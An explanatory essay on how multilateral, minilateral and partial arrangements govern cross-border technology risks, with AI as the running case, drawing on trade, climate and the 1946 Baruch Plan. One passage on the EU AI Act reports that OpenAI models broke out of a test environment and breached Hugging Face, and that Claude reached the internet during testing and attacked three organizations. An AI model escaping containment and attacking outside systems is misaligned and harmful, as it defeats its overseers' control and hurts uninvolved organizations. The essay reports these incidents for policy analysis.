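# Multilateralism and partial globalism in governing transnational technology risks

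## What are multilateralism and partial globalism?

Multilateralism is cooperation among three or more states under rules that apply equally to all of them. Partial globalism means governing a cross-border problem through institutions deliberately limited in membership, subject or authority. Both ideas are relevant to technology because some technologies can hurt people far from the country that makes or uses them, and no government has jurisdiction everywhere the harm can reach.

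Suppose a company in one country releases an artificial intelligence (AI) model that is good at finding flaws in software, and criminals in a second country use it to shut down hospitals in a third. The third country can pass laws requiring its hospitals to secure their networks, but its laws do not reach the company, so it depends on the company's home government to act. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that national rules leave such gaps because the side effects of AI cross borders and the firms that develop it can operate in several jurisdictions at once.

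The few states whose companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could instead agree among themselves to test models before release. A small group can decide more easily, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out, though it may have more trouble enlisting other countries later. Alternatively, nearly every state could join a single treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) leans toward this approach. It proposes a stronger role for the United Nations and a system, modeled on the World Health Organization's epidemic reporting, in which companies and laboratories carry out standardized risk assessments and share their findings.

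The most ambitious option is a world authority with the power to make and enforce rules for every state in at least one field. Such a body could order the company to withdraw its model even if the home government objected. None exists for AI, and a majority of states cannot impose one on the rest. Under international law, a state takes on obligations only by its own consent, as the economist William Nordhaus explains in *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

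### Two tests of multilateralism

Robert Keohane, a political scientist known for his work on international institutions, defined multilateralism in 1990 as the coordination of national policies in groups of three or more states. Ruggie argued in *Multilateralism* (1992) that this definition is too loose because, by relying on the number of states, it includes arrangements that scholars had long regarded as bilateral.

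Ruggie's main example is the trade system that Hjalmar Schacht devised for Nazi Germany from 1934. Germany negotiated separately with each partner over the goods to be exchanged, their quantities and their prices. It often bought more than it sold, then required the partner to spend the difference on investments in Germany or overpriced German goods. Payments went through central banks instead of currency markets. A German importer paid marks to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, and the foreign seller collected its own currency from its own central bank. Many of the partners were smaller, weaker states in East Central Europe, the Balkans and Latin America. The system coordinated economic relations among far more than three states and could in principle have covered the globe, so it meets Keohane's numerical criterion. But each deal applied to only one partner and one set of products,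 and the system was discriminatory by design.

Ruggie calls an institution multilateral when it coordinates three or more states on the basis of "generalized" principles of conduct. These principles set the right behaviour for a whole class of actions, whatever the parties' interests or the pressures of the moment. The standard example in trade is most-favoured-nation treatment, the central rule of the post-war General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Two GATT members could bargain over a tariff in private, much as Schacht did, but the lower tariff then applied to every other member.

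In Ruggie's account, such rules lead members to treat the matter the rules cover as indivisible, so that what happens to one member concerns all. The rules also lead members to expect what Keohane called diffuse reciprocity, in which each gains roughly its share overall and over time without demanding an equal return on every exchange.

The difference is clearest in defence. In an ordinary alliance, state A promises to help B if C attacks. In a system of collective security, A also promises to help C if B attacks, so A cannot know beforehand who the enemy will be. The League of the Three Emperors, a nineteenth-century alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, had enough members to be multilateral but was not. NATO is partly multilateral because it protects only its own members but treats an attack on Norway the same way as an attack on Britain.

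Ruggie argues that states construct indivisibility. Peace, for example, becomes indivisible when states act as if it were. The same should hold for technological risks. Even if a hazard can cross every border, governments may still deal with it through private bargains, each pursuing its own interests.

An institution can meet the stricter test without universal membership or identical duties for every member. Five states can form a multilateral institution, and Ruggie allows that international regimes are often highly asymmetrical. A treaty that imposes heavier duties on rich countries than on poor ones can therefore qualify if it classifies countries by a general criterion. It is debatable how much duties can differ before the rule simply grants favours to particular countries.

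Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ruggie's definition to AI and looks for general principles in documents that states have jointly agreed. He finds three: AI opens a new epoch, its spread is inevitable, and it brings both opportunities and risks. By Ruggie's standard this is a rather thin multilateralism, because these principles are shared beliefs about a technology and, unlike most-favoured-nation treatment, do not specify what a government must do in a particular case.

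### Minilateral agreements and clubs

A minilateral agreement includes only the few states thought sufficient to make a difference to a problem. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining "minilateralism" in 1992, but the practice is older than the term. The summits that became the Group of Seven began at Rambouillet, France, in 1975, and governments set up the Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, in 1989.

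The journalist Moisés Naím made the word "minilateralism" popular in 2009. In *Minilateralism*, he wrote that large negotiations had produced almost nothing for over a decade and that governments should give up trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree. Instead, they should invite the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on the problem. He called this the "magic number" and worked it out case by case. For climate change it was about 20, since the top 20 polluters produced 75 percent of greenhouse gas emissions. For trade it was the Group of Twenty, with 85 percent of the world economy, and for nuclear proliferation it was 21. Naím expected the excluded countries to call this undemocratic, and answered that a small deal should stay open to any country willing to accept its rules.

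Naím's method of adding up countries' shares of a problem works best when the harm is cumulative. Countries that produce three quarters of emissions cause roughly three quarters of the problem. The method is a poorer guide to a danger that a single country outside the group could cause alone. For nuclear weapons, Naím listed the countries that had the bomb and several other powers that cared about it, instead of using shares.

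A club is a group of states whose members get benefits, or escape penalties, that outsiders do not. Clubs can be large, and Nordhaus counts both NATO and the World Trade Organization as examples. A successful club needs a benefit that members can share and dues low enough that each member still comes out ahead. It must also be able to exclude or penalize outsiders at low cost, and no member should want to leave. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members would each keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide, say $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff of perhaps 2 percent on all imports from nonmembers. The tariff is meant to discourage free riding, or benefiting from others' restraint without sharing its cost.

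A minilateral agreement does not have to be a club. Twenty large polluters could promise each other to cut emissions without offering members any exclusive benefit, since everyone would get the cooler climate.

### The limits in partial globalism

"Partial globalism" has no settled definition in the literature, and the best-known similar phrase has a different meaning. Keohane (2001), in *Governance in a Partially Globalized World*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association, used the phrase to describe a world with dense ties across borders, in which separate states and their boundaries still mattered a great deal. Someone could accept that description and still want a world government, or no international institutions at all. Keohane himself argued that globalization produces discord and so requires effective governance, but that effective institutions are hard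 to create and maintain. He compared the task to that of the founders of the United States, who also had to design institutions for a polity of unprecedented size and diversity. He wanted institutions that could run on self-interest, because altruism would not sustain them, but were also accountable and open to participation.

Partial globalism as a way of governing is a matter of design, and designers can set three limits independently of one another.

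Membership is the most visible way an agreement can be partial, since it may admit only certain states, based on region, capability or invitation. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, started with a small group of countries and grew to include every country.

An agreement can also be narrow in subject. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. For AI, Tallberg and colleagues contrast "horizontal" rules, which span several policy areas, with "vertical" ones, which cover a single area or application. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is horizontal, while a treaty on autonomous weapons alone would be vertical.

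The remaining limit is authority, which is how much power over their own conduct members give to the institution. Nearly every state belongs to the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, but each chooses its own target.

The word "deliberately" in the definition excludes agreements that were meant to be global but fell short. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, is an example. It was meant to grow into a comprehensive system but ended up covering a modest part of the world's emissions. A fair complaint is that the definition is very wide. If one limit is enough, nearly every international institution counts, and only a body with every state as a member, an open-ended remit and power to command would fall outside. The label is therefore of little use without details of which limit the designers chose and how tight they made it.

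### How an agreement binds a state

Authority starts with states' consent, which they give in stages. Negotiators first adopt a treaty, which fixes its wording. Governments then sign it, usually to show support and an intention to go further, though some treaties let a "definitive" signature bind the state at once. More often, a state becomes bound by ratification, a formal confirmation that in many countries needs the legislature's approval. A state that never signed can join by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. According to the *Glossary of select depositary terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, accession is possible only if the treaty provides for it or all its parties later agree to allow it.

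None of this brings the treaty into force. A treaty takes effect on the terms set out in its own text, often a set time after a fixed number of states have ratified it, according to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022). Even then, it binds only the states that have consented. By the time of Naím's essay, 184 countries had ratified the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States, then the second-largest polluter, never did, so the protocol's limits did not apply to it.

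States can also make promises without legal force. Negotiators often call a text a "declaration" to show that it states aspirations and is not intended to create obligations. Lawyers call such texts soft law and treaties hard law, and Tallberg and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. A text's legal force can change over time. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not originally meant to be binding, but its provisions have since become binding as customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. Natorski finds that international commitments on AI are mostly soft law. Companies and civil society groups take part in discussions, but states still set the agenda and make the decisions.

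A treaty can bind states while giving little authority to any outside body. States can agree to a strict rule and leave each party to police itself. They delegate more authority when they let an outside body inspect them or settle their disputes, and more still when they let it issue new rules without each member's further consent. Most discussions of "strong" treaties don't distinguish between how binding the commitments are and how much authority states delegate.

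### Regime complexes

Few cross-border problems fall under a single institution. According to Orsini's *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, environmental scholars noticed in the early 2000s that several bodies were making rules on the same subject, genetic resources, with no clear hierarchy among them. They called such a set of overlapping institutions a regime complex.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place regime complexes in the middle of a spectrum. One end is a single institution that governs the whole subject through comprehensive, hierarchical rules, and the other is a set of scattered bodies with weak links or none. An issue's place on the spectrum depends mostly on states' interests. If nearly all the most powerful states want similar things across a broad subject, they build one institution and rival institutions do not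 survive. Trade under GATT came close to this for decades. If their interests diverge, major states may prefer a regime complex to any single institution they could realistically get.

Climate policy around 2010 was of the second sort. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change hosted the main negotiations. The Group of Twenty's 2009 Pittsburgh summit made little progress on emissions but agreed to reduce fossil fuel subsidies. The World Bank ran climate funds, some formally separate from the UN process. Some studies had concluded that the Montreal Protocol did more than the Kyoto Protocol to limit greenhouse gases, because many ozone-destroying chemicals also trap heat.

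Three of the climate institutions that Keohane and Victor describe set the limits of partial globalism quite differently:

| Institution | Membership | Subject | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Nearly universal | Climate change as a whole | Hosts negotiations; cannot impose emission limits on a state that has not accepted them |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Universal | Evidence about climate change | Reviews the science; makes no rules |
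| Asia-Pacific Partnership | Six countries | Low-carbon technology | Joint research and deployment; no emission targets |

The Intergovernmental Panel cannot require its members to do anything, which may well be why every country has joined.

Keohane and Victor think a regime complex, a loosely linked set of institutions, can work better than any comprehensive system governments would actually accept, mainly because it adapts more easily as knowledge and policy change. They concede that this looseness does not guarantee good results, since governments can move an awkward issue from one forum to another and the institutions can conflict. They count the Asia-Pacific Partnership among the disappointments. The United States created it as an alternative to the Kyoto Protocol and meant to attract members by offering commercial advantages in clean technology. But parts of the Bush administration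 opposed any effort to reduce warming, and few people found the offer credible.

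## When is national regulation not enough?

International agreements take years to negotiate and limit what governments can do, so they are worthwhile only where countries cannot protect themselves with their own laws. Often they can. If a factory's waste poisons only the river beside it, the government there can ban the dumping, and the people who bear the burden of the ban also benefit from it.

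National law is not enough when the danger starts in another country. In 2003 severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread around the world within weeks after the Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret. China had no legal duty to report it, as the economist Scott Barrett explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). The International Health Regulations, the basic global rules on infectious disease, then required countries to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Other governments could screen travellers and isolate patients, but they could not make China warn them.

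### How many states have to act

Barrett treats protection from such dangers as a global public good. It benefits every country, including those that pay nothing for it, and one country's enjoyment of it leaves no less for the others. His book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) divides these goods into five types, according to whose effort decides how much of the good the world gets. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reprinted his summary of them, on which this table draws:

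| Type | Who must act | Example | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One state, or one coalition | Asteroid defence | Not normally |
| Weakest link | Every state | Smallpox eradication | Yes, unless states only need to coordinate |
| Total effort | Enough states to account for most of the problem | Limiting climate change | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Every state able to do the forbidden thing | Not testing nuclear weapons | Yes |
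| Shared standards | Enough states to make the standard worth using | Design rules for oil tankers | No |

A country will pay for a single best effort alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose a system to deflect asteroids costs $10 billion. A country that values the protection at $30 billion will build it, and everyone else gets the same protection for free. If the three most interested countries value it at only $5 billion each, none will build it alone. Together they would gain $5 billion more than they spend, so they need to agree on how to split the cost.

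Barrett argues that the polio vaccines were worth their cost to the United States alone, where a private charity, the March of Dimes, funded the research. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, needed several governments to share the expense. Vaccines for tropical diseases often get neither kind of support, because they are needed mainly in countries with little money. So national action supplies this type of good mainly when a rich country has the problem. Barrett also lists geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, which one country might be able to carry out alone against the wishes of others.

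Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, since the disease could return from any place where it survived. In 1967 it still killed 1.5 million to 2 million people, and countries that had long been free of it kept vaccinating. Barrett puts the benefits of eradication at about $1.35 billion a year and the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1, but the only cost in that ratio is $98 million of international aid. Poor countries paid about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating smallpox within their own borders, so the return on all the money spent was lower, though still very high. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating too. The campaign nearly failed because some poor countries couldn't afford to finish and voluntary contributions from abroad were small.

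Cutting carbon dioxide emissions is a total effort good, since a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Large emitters do matter, but each gets only part of the benefit of its own cuts, so left to itself it will cut too little.

Mutual restraint costs little money, but every capable state has to hold back while trusting the others to do the same. Barrett puts bans on nuclear testing and some biotechnology research in this group. Anomaly objects to counting a ban on therapeutic cloning as a public good, because everyone should be able to recognize a public good as a benefit, and it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion about medical cloning. The same objection applies to many new technologies. If governments disagree about whether an activity is dangerous, calling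 a ban on it a public good assumes that it is.

Shared standards need the least institutional support. Gibraltar switched to driving on the right in 1929 to reduce accidents on the roads to Spain, Sweden did the same in 1967 for similar reasons, and neither needed a treaty. Aviation takes more planning. Under the rules of the UN's civil aviation agency, pilots on international flights must speak English or the local language, and air traffic controllers must speak both. But a pilot gains nothing by using a language the controllers don't understand, so the rule needs little enforcement.

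One technology can raise several of these problems at once. AI Impacts applied Barrett's scheme to AI far more capable than humans and classed the technical work of controlling such a system as a single best effort problem. It classed stopping one country from seizing the benefits as a mutual restraint problem. AI Impacts assumed that governments would run AI development, but companies now do most of it. A model that criminals could use to attack hospitals anywhere looks more like a weakest link problem, because everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build one.

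### Leakage

A country that acts alone on a total effort problem may also push the activity to places where its restriction does not apply, which is called leakage. If a country bans 100 units of a risky kind of production and producers abroad make 70 more units in response, the world total falls by only 30, and the leakage rate is 70 percent. This can happen without any factory relocating, because customers can switch to foreign suppliers, who then expand. Barrett calls this trade leakage and notes that it penalizes countries for acting unilaterally.

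The ban's effect depends on where the harm falls. If the danger stays close to the plant, the country is rid of the risk from all 100 units, though people abroad now live near 70 more. If the danger crosses borders, the country gives up 100 units but is protected from only 30. The ban can even increase total risk if foreign producers are less careful. At a leakage rate of 70 percent, this happens once a unit made abroad is more than about 1.43 times as dangerous as the unit it replaces, because 70 times 1.43 is roughly 100.

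Estimates of real leakage are mostly lower than in this example. Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 25 studies that used economic models to predict what would happen if only some countries limited carbon emissions. Estimated leakage was usually between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14 percent. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) used data on actual trade and estimated that countries with emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without limits by about 8 percent. Effects of this size are enough to weaken a national policy but not to cancel it. But carbon is a favourable case, because power stations and cement works serve nearby customers and are hard to move. An activity that needs only a laboratory and a few specialists could leak far more.

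### Is there a race to the bottom?

Governments may also weaken their rules, or never pass them, because they fear losing business to countries with laxer rules. If each government cuts its standards in response to the others, the result is a race to the bottom. This theory consists of two claims: that strict rules drive business away, and that governments respond by relaxing them.

Economists have tested the claim about business most thoroughly for pollution rules. Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues (1995), in *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, reviewed the early research and found little evidence of a large effect on trade or plant location. One reason is that most industries spend a small share of their budgets on complying with environmental rules, far less than on wages. Later work with better methods did find an effect. Levinson and Taylor (2008),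 in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. For the average industry, regulation accounted for about a tenth of the growth in trade.

The evidence on how governments respond is more mixed. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, compared 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that labour standards in one country tended to fall when they fell elsewhere. The link was stronger for the enforcement of labour laws than for the laws themselves. By contrast, Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, studied 90 developing countries and found that those exporting to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves,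 although the effect on practice was weaker.

Together, the two studies suggest that trade can improve written laws while competition weakens enforcement, which is harder for outsiders to see. Both rest on correlations, and neither can capture the rules that governments were too nervous to propose. Still, standards have not collapsed everywhere that trade is free, so arguing for an international agreement on the ground that free trade must make them collapse overstates the case.

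### The case for acting alone

A single government can move quickly. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, from most aerosol sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. A legislature acting alone does not have to wait for the most reluctant country or weaken its law to win that country's signature, and it can correct a mistake without renegotiating a treaty.

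National governments answer to the people who live under their rules, at least in democracies. Voters who dislike a safety law can remove the politicians who passed it, but they have little influence over a compromise among dozens of foreign ministries. Barrett, who wants more international cooperation, concedes much of this point. He argues that people in different countries want different things and that no ideal method exists for turning their preferences into one collective choice. A common rule therefore favours some people over others.

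Separate national rules also let countries learn from one another. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made the classic argument in 1932 that one state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." This is a strong reason not to adopt uniform rules before anyone knows which ones work. If every country adopts the same bad test for AI models, no country can show that a different test works better. But Brandeis's condition that others face no risk is hard to meet. A country that tries lax rules on a dangerous pathogen, for example, also endangers its neighbours, whether or not they agreed to the experiment.

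Strict rules can also spread without any agreement. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect." American law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers met those limits to keep selling in such a large market. Other states adopted them, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national standard. The effect also reached Europe. German companies that already built cleaner cars for American buyers had less to fear from strict European rules than their French and Italian competitors did, and Germany pressed for such rules.

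Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, made a similar argument about the European Union (EU) in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. She set out five conditions under which a single jurisdiction can regulate the world:

- It has a market too large for companies to abandon.
- It has officials with the expertise and legal power to enforce its rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as capital.
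- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to run separate versions.

Bradford calls the effect de facto when companies voluntarily apply the rule worldwide, and de jure when foreign governments copy it into law, often because exporters there already comply and want local competitors to do the same.

The condition about a single standard is often the one that fails. When the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in May 2018, Microsoft extended its core rights to customers worldwide. Reuters reported that Facebook was instead moving some 1.5 billion non-European users from a contract with its Irish subsidiary to one with its American parent, which put them beyond the law's reach. Both companies faced the same law at the same time, so market size alone cannot explain the difference. Facebook could split its users by country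 at little cost and made its money from their data.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to govern AI through market access. Because it applies across 27 member states, it is itself a case of partial globalism, with limited membership but a great deal of authority. For a company in San Francisco or Beijing, though, it works much like the law of one very large country. The act covers companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

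Companies that provide general-purpose AI models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025. Those with the most advanced models must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one, and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses. For the first year, the Commission could only talk to providers about compliance. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order companies to reduce risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine a company for refusing to supply information, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

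The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, needs enough staff to use these strong powers. The advocacy group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It is therefore in doubt whether the EU meets Bradford's condition about capable officials.

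The EU has delayed other parts of the act. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay does not affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

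The EU has postponed some expensive duties without making a general retreat. The Council, which represents the member governments, presented the change as a step toward "a more competitive European Union," which sounds like the fear behind a race to the bottom. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late. The same law bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and it gives companies less time to start marking AI-generated content.

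Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have given the European Commission its first hard case. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

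The act may not cover the two breaches, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute that the act reaches so far. If the lawyers are right, a law that works through the sale of products can do little about accidents that happen before there is a product to sell.

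There is little public evidence that companies apply the EU AI Act's rules worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that some of the rules would spread this way. Their reasoning is sound for the most advanced models, because a company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities to comply with the act has tested the same model it sells in Brazil. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing its code of practice, which sets out ways to meet the act's duties. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

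Even if companies fully complied with the EU's AI Act, that would not prove the act had changed their behavior. Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies for testing their models for dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the act became law. Companies can also treat Europe separately. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new versions of its Llama models that handle images as well as text, although it complained mainly about privacy law. South Korea's AI law is a better sign of the act's influence. It took effect in January 2026 and, like the EU's, puts heavier duties on systems used for important decisions about people. The US federal government, which opposes global governance of AI, has not followed the EU's approach.

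The threat of exclusion from the EU market works only on companies that want European customers. If a developer gives up that market, criminals elsewhere can still use its model to attack a European hospital.

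## Why not give the job to a world authority?

A world authority would close that gap, because no developer could escape its rules by leaving a market. Governments came closest to creating one in 1946. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every country put the dangerous parts of its nuclear industry under an international body. The offer failed within a year. Philosophers and political scientists still disagree about whether the world needs such a body or would be safer without one.

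### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission of 12 countries to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. They were David Lilienthal, their chairman, who ran a public power agency called the Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It recommended an international Atomic Development Authority.

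The consultants wanted the authority itself to control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make material for bombs. Nobody else could lawfully do any of these things, so an inspector who found a national uranium mine would need no further evidence of a violation. In the words of the chapter in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The consultants rejected a plan in which countries would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check, because the same mines and reactors could supply power stations or weapons, and an inspector would have to guess what the owner intended.

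Countries could still run research reactors and make radioactive materials for medicine under licence. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such denaturing is technically impossible. The authority would also spread its own plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, its rivals could seize the plants on theirs, and nobody would gain a decisive lead.

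President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to represent the United States on the commission. Baruch presented his version on 14 June 1946. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies, but his main change was to deny the veto to any country that broke the atomic treaty. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could use its veto to block Security Council action against itself. In the speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives in full, Baruch argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

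The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons immediately and destroy existing ones, which at that point were all American, within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the Security Council could impose sanctions too, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

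The two sides then moved closer on paper. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By December Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make their everyday decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment.

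On 30 December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's terms by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called the vote a triumph for the American plan. But the report only made recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto them. By early 1947 the plan had failed, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. When governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, they gave it much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed.

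### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. One was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, while the United States kept its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The plan required them to disclose both. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would know far more about its rival. Gromyko's plan had the same defect in reverse, since the Americans would have disarmed before they could be sure nobody else was building a bomb.

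Inspection created a similar problem. To be confident that there was no secret bomb program, American inspectors would have needed access to much of the Soviet Union. Stalin regarded such access as a threat to the country's security. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a monitoring scheme that would have satisfied both governments.

Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough to take these risks. Many American officials saw the bomb as the answer to the large Soviet army in Europe, and they expected the United States to be the only country that had it for many years. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

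The veto probably mattered least, though it took up most of the public argument. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann both pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could punish it only by threatening war. Abolishing the veto would not have made that threat safer to carry out. Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

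Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, but they warn that it is a single case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers on AI mostly treat the episode as a warning. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology. That may be right, but a partial system can still leave people in danger, even if it is all that governments will accept.

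### The case for global governance

In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if atomic bombs had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, governments could not have kept the method secret for long or removed those materials from every home. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain about 8,000 such people.

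Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of inventions will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition." In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

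The way to prevent the disaster depends on who can cause it. If individuals can, every country needs extremely effective policing, and a single country that refuses endangers all the others. To illustrate how far this might go, Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour. If states might attack because whoever strikes first wins, better policing at home helps little, and the world needs an institution that can restrain governments. If the damage builds up from millions of small acts, as with greenhouse gases, an institution has to stop countries from free riding, but it can tolerate a few cheats. Bostrom also allows for a purely accidental disaster, in which even well-coordinated governments go ahead with an invention because they have misjudged the risk.

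Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom objects to the natural compromise of waiting until a specific danger appears, because international agreements can take decades, while a method of mass destruction could spread online within days. But that argument could justify preparing for any imaginable danger. Bostrom accepts that its strength depends on the probability that such an invention exists, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

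In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that people are secure only when their political institutions extend as far as the violence that can reach them. In his view, gunpowder made city-states too small to protect their people, and nuclear missiles have done the same to even the largest countries. Kenneth Waltz, another political scientist, thought instead that fear of retaliation makes nuclear-armed states cautious, so they can keep the peace without a common government. The great powers have avoided nuclear war so far, which fits Waltz's view, but several close calls during the Cold War suggest that luck may have helped.

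Deudney wants states to bind one another through arms control and shared institutions. He does not think the world needs an all-powerful central government, which he considers a threat to freedom in its own right. His historical model is the early United States, whose member states gave up some powers but kept their own militias. His argument therefore supports worldwide restraints in one field rather than a world state.

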